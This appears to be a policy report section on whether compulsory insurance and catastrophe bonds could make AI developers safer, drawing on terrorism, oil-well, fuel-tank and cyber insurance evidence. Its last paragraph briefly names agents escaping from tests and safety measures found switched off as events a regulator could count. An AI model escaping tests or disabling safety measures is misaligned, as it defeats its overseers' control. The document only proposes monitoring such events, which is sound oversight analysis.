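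The price may also fail to reward safety, because investors know much less than developers about the risks. Suppose one developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a disaster and another has a 5% chance, but investors cannot tell them apart. They would charge both for the average risk, 2.75%. If the bonds were voluntary, the safer developer would have little reason to issue them, because the price would be more than five times its own expected loss. If they were compulsory, both developers would pay the same, and the price would give neither a reason to become safer.

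Trading in catastrophe bonds brings out hidden information only if the people who have it can trade. A developer's safety staff know the most, but insider-trading rules or their contracts would probably keep them out. A specialist modelling firm usually estimates the risk before a catastrophe bond goes on sale, according to *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025). That firm has a century of storm records for hurricanes, but for AI it would face the same lack of evidence as an insurer. Bonds could therefore add capital once someone had a credible estimate of the risk, but they would be a poor way to produce that estimate.

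### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Terrorism is the closest precedent for a sudden withdrawal of cover. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers mostly covered terrorism without charging for it, much as many now cover AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost the American economy about $150bn in 2026 prices. About $14bn of this was loss of life and $42bn was property damage. Most of the rest was business lost because frightened people changed their behaviour.

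Some building projects stopped when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, because many bank loans required it. Even so, the total cost of the 2001 attacks was less than three times the direct damage. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars, which is at least twenty times the direct damage. The government did step in quickly after the 2001 attacks, and AI may come to matter to more businesses than terrorism cover did, but neither difference clearly justifies so large a gap.

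The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses from an attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the losses above the deductible and the insurer pays the rest. The programme covers up to $100bn of losses a year.

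Suppose an insurer with $1bn of such premiums faces $1.2bn of claims. It pays the first $200m and a fifth of the remaining $1bn, or $400m in total, and the government pays the other $800m. If industry-wide losses are below a legal threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial premiums. Above the threshold, taxpayers may have to bear the cost.

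The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program restored the market for terrorism cover, and Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that it had strengthened private terrorism insurance. It would not cover most AI disasters, because it does not cover accidents. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies also says that the programme was meant to reverse insurers' exclusion of terrorism, whereas cyber insurers still sell cover but face correlated losses. AI insurance has both problems, and requiring insurers to offer cover would address the exclusions but not the correlated losses.

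The sharing rule also creates moral hazard. Suppose an insurer that already covers many offices in one district considers adding another $100m building there. If an attack on the district would take it past its deductible, the new policy adds only $20m to its worst loss. The insurer pays nothing in advance for the government's $80m share, so it has little reason to charge more for the concentration or to spread its business across other cities. Surcharges after an attack could also fall on the customers of more cautious insurers. For evidence of moral hazard, Trout and colleagues cite a 2011 study of the corporate terrorism insurance market by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky.

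The same rule could do more damage in AI insurance, because an insurer can influence a developer's safety much more than it can influence terrorists. If a $3m inspection would prevent $10m a year of expected losses above the deductible, the insurer would save only $2m and would not pay for the inspection. The Treasury could correct this by charging insurers in advance for its share of the risk, but it would need an estimate of the odds, which insurers don't have.

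## Whether compulsory insurance makes firms safer

Every plan for an insured cap assumes that insurers will watch their clients and charge the careful ones less. In Shavell's theory, this works only when the insurer can observe how much care a client takes. Economists have measured the results in two American industries, oil production and petrol stations, where many small companies could do more damage than they could pay for and accidents were common enough for researchers to count.

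Compulsory insurance can reduce accidents by driving companies that cannot afford it out of the market, or by making the remaining companies more careful. The second effect matters more for the richest AI developers, because a premium is unlikely to drive out a company with $250bn.

### Oil wells in Texas

When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to plug it, or it may leak oil and contaminated water. A small company could instead go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, usually an outside firm's promise to pay if the producer does not clean up. The requirement took effect from March 2002, as each company's yearly licence came up for renewal. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when it began to apply to them.

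*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records on thousands of producers to measure how many left the industry after the rule took effect. About 10% of companies would normally have left in a year, and the rule raised that by 5 to 7 percentage points. According to the paper's online appendix, 28% of the smallest fifth of companies, which produced less than about 1,100 barrels a year, left in the first year of the rule, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%.

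Most of the oil and gas that small companies gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 15.6% of leases were transferred that year, compared with 9% in the years before and after. The smallest 80% also cut their output by about 5% once they had to post a bond.

Before the rule, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month, and afterward they abandoned about three. Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about a quarter per lease, and by a third among the smaller producers. Large producers' violations did not change, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research. It attributes the fall partly to better practices and partly to the small drillers with the worst records leaving the industry.

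Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, are the closest thing in the study to a disaster. Before the law, Texas had about one a year for every ten active drilling rigs. The rate then fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The margin of error on the second figure is wide, ranging from a fall of about 5% to one of 97%. He also could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so it is unclear whether careless drillers left or the remaining ones took more care.

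The evidence that the rule pushed out weak companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved the others. The Texas rule is also not a test of ordinary insurance, because the firm that issues a bond can normally recover from the producer whatever it pays out. The producer's own money stays at stake, which would not be the case under an ordinary policy.

Later events in the industry also show that such a rule can weaken. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site, reports that Texas set its bond amounts in the early 1990s and that they are now far too low to cover the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with what 13 states had spent on plugging abandoned wells, and found that in 11 of them the bonds were too small to cover the average well.

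Companies can also sell the assets that expose them to liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells earning little money are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. Transferred wells produce about as much as others, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. A duty to insure an AI model would have the same weakness if it did not bind whoever later acquired the model.

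### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks give better evidence on companies that stay in business. Steel tanks corrode, and a leak can contaminate drinking water. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners to have $1m of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged about $100 a tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and raised the rest of their money from a fuel tax.

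Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. One large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a very old single-walled one. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, which was more than the roughly $2,700 cost of spending the money a year earlier.

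Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records on about 236,000 tanks. Almost every owner uses a state fund where one exists, because taxpayers bear most of the cost. The comparison therefore avoids a common problem in insurance research, where careful and careless people choose different policies. The table gives annual leaks per 100 stations. The first three rows include closed stations, which rarely leak.

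| Stations | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois, all | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana, all | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |
| Michigan, open throughout | 8.08 | 3.51 | 57% |
| Illinois, open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 | 41% |
| Indiana, open throughout | 6.04 | 3.84 | 36% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks more than Illinois's, or 23% of its starting level. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved over $400m in clean-up costs.

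Pricing insurance by risk led Michigan to improve more than Illinois, and about half of the difference came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations took tanks out of service, and their number of tanks more than 20 years old held steady while it rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had been more likely to leak.

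However, Michigan was the only state that made the switch, and it was unusual. Before 1995 its stations had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois, so Michigan had more to gain from the federal deadline. This probably explains some of the gap but not all. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have been about 3.5 instead of 2.56. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that had since closed their funds to new claims.

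Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, since a reported leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. But an owner who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day. Inspectors also tested the soil whenever a station closed or replaced a tank, a check that has no equivalent for AI developers.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, another study of fuel tanks, that compulsory cover also makes the regulator's job easier. An official can check whether a station has a policy much more easily than whether it looks after its tanks. The insurer then has to check how the tanks are looked after, and the arrangement works only if it does.

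Insurance can make people less careful when the insurer cannot observe how they behave. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They concluded that deaths rose as more drivers became insured, because insured drivers had less to lose from a crash. A car insurer knows a driver's record and vehicle but not how carefully he drives, whereas a fuel tank's age and material are on file.

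### Cyber insurance

The American government once hoped insurance would improve computer security in the same way. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), officials expected insurers to learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them, and update their demands each year, much faster than a regulator could. Cyber insurance grew, but Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that it did little to improve security.

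Most cyber insurers set premiums by a client's revenue and industry. A company with excellent security paid much the same as a careless competitor of the same size, so premiums gave neither much reason to improve. The insurers relied on long questionnaires, which miss important details. A company could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at log-in but have forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts.

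Most insurers lack the expertise to inspect clients' systems properly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that brokers and clients also press for light checks, and that insurers comply for fear of losing business to competitors.

The insurers also had poor data. The law made companies report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020. The surge surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

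Insurers should at least have learned from claims which safeguards were missing when an attack succeeded. But the lawyers they provide to oversee investigations sometimes do not want missing safeguards recorded, because the victims could use the record in court. Liability thus kept insurers from getting some of the information they needed to reduce the risk. Strict liability for AI developers would weaken the motive to avoid such records, unless developers could still lose their cap for gross negligence.

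This evidence is weaker than the evidence on fuel tanks because Schwarcz and Wolff argue from how insurers behave, without comparing attacks on similar companies with and without cover. According to a more favourable account in Tech Policy Press, insurers' nervousness about cyber risk in the 2010s helped make two-factor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible, since an insurer can spread one simple, visible safeguard without being able to judge a client's overall security.

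Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurance to work reasonably well for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may become frequent enough to study. They expect it to fail for agents and chatbots, because companies can hide many of the harms, the systems change quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They would start instead with rules requiring companies to report incidents and to test and audit their systems. Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, two decades after California's first law on data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that regulators choosing safeguards for AI would face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

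The mutual insurer that Trout recommends for AI developers would at least have no rivals trying to win customers by asking fewer questions. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to share data on incidents and to require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. That requirement would work directly against the lawyers' habit of leaving things out, but it would not help with disasters that have produced no claims.

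### Insurers as regulators

These cases bear on an academic argument over whether insurers can do the work of regulators. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers are often better than governments at collecting and using the information needed to set safety standards. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that regulators are not paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. They find that in some fields the law has shrunk to a simple rule about who is liable, and insurers do the rest of the regulating.

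Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do merely limits the damage that insurance causes. A fuel-tank policy with a $5,000 deductible gives the owner some reason to prevent leaks. But an uninsured owner who could pay would bear the whole cost of a leak, about $125,000 on average, so the deductible restores only part of the incentive that the policy removed. As Trout reports, they also point to insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, and to others that encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

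Trout would settle such disputes by asking whether insurance, after allowing for moral hazard, brings care closer to the best level than it would have been without insurance. Neither of the two main studies quite applies this test to ordinary insurance. Yin and colleagues compared insurance that rewards care with insurance that ignores it, and Boomhower compared having a bond with having no cover. Both results fit Ben-Shahar and Logue's view that a private party with money at risk can change behaviour. They also fit Abraham and Schwarcz's view, because a wealthy tank owner without insurance might have been at least as careful.

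The case for insurance is stronger when tank owners could not pay for a leak, because a premium based on the age of their tanks can give them more reason to replace old tanks than the threat of a lawsuit would.

### Disasters that have never happened

Trout argues that insurance could help most against catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers do not punish a company for these risks beforehand and managers tend to underestimate them. But he says that what insurers achieve in practice depends partly on how frequent, predictable and familiar the losses are. Catastrophes are rare, hard to predict and unfamiliar.

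Compulsory insurance increases spending on care less when premiums only partly track risk. In the earlier example of a $500bn catastrophe, a duty to insure up to $20bn raises a $5bn developer's yearly spending on care from $9m to $19m if its premium moves exactly with its risk. If the premium moves only half as much as the risk, the developer spends about $15m, and if it moves a tenth as much, about $10m. A premium based on revenue and industry, as in cyber insurance, would not raise its spending at all.

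Tank insurers could get close to the first case because they understood how tanks fail. Corrosion takes years, and insurers had learned from thousands of leaks that a tank's age and material predict most of them. Nobody knows which features of an AI system predict a catastrophe. Insurers would have to reward precautions that seem sensible, such as tight security around a model or the ability to shut it down quickly, with no past losses to show how much each one helps.

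The insurance industry's best historical examples have the same limit, because they come from fields where experts could learn from repeated accidents. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and helped to reduce deaths sharply. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for rare disasters, but there the regulator and the operators' own inspectors were mostly responsible for improving safety.

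If researchers counted only disasters, they could not tell whether compulsory insurance had worked. To distinguish a 23% reduction, the size of the effect in Michigan, from chance, they would need to observe roughly 130 catastrophes without the rule and 100 with it.

The other effect, pushing out companies that cannot afford cover, is better established but may help less with AI. In Texas the smallest producers included many of the worst polluters, so their departure made the industry safer. The most capable AI models cost billions to train, so the companies able to cause the largest disasters are mostly rich. Compulsory cover could usefully remove a reckless start-up that sells a dangerous service, but it could also remove careful start-ups without affecting the riskiest models.

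A regulator could still learn something by counting frequent events, such as break-ins at AI companies, agents escaping from tests, and safety measures found switched off, and comparing developers before and after they had to insure. If these events fell most at the companies whose insurers inspected them closely, that would be a good sign that insurers were making developers more careful. But a developer could reduce all of them and still miss the failure that leads to a catastrophe.
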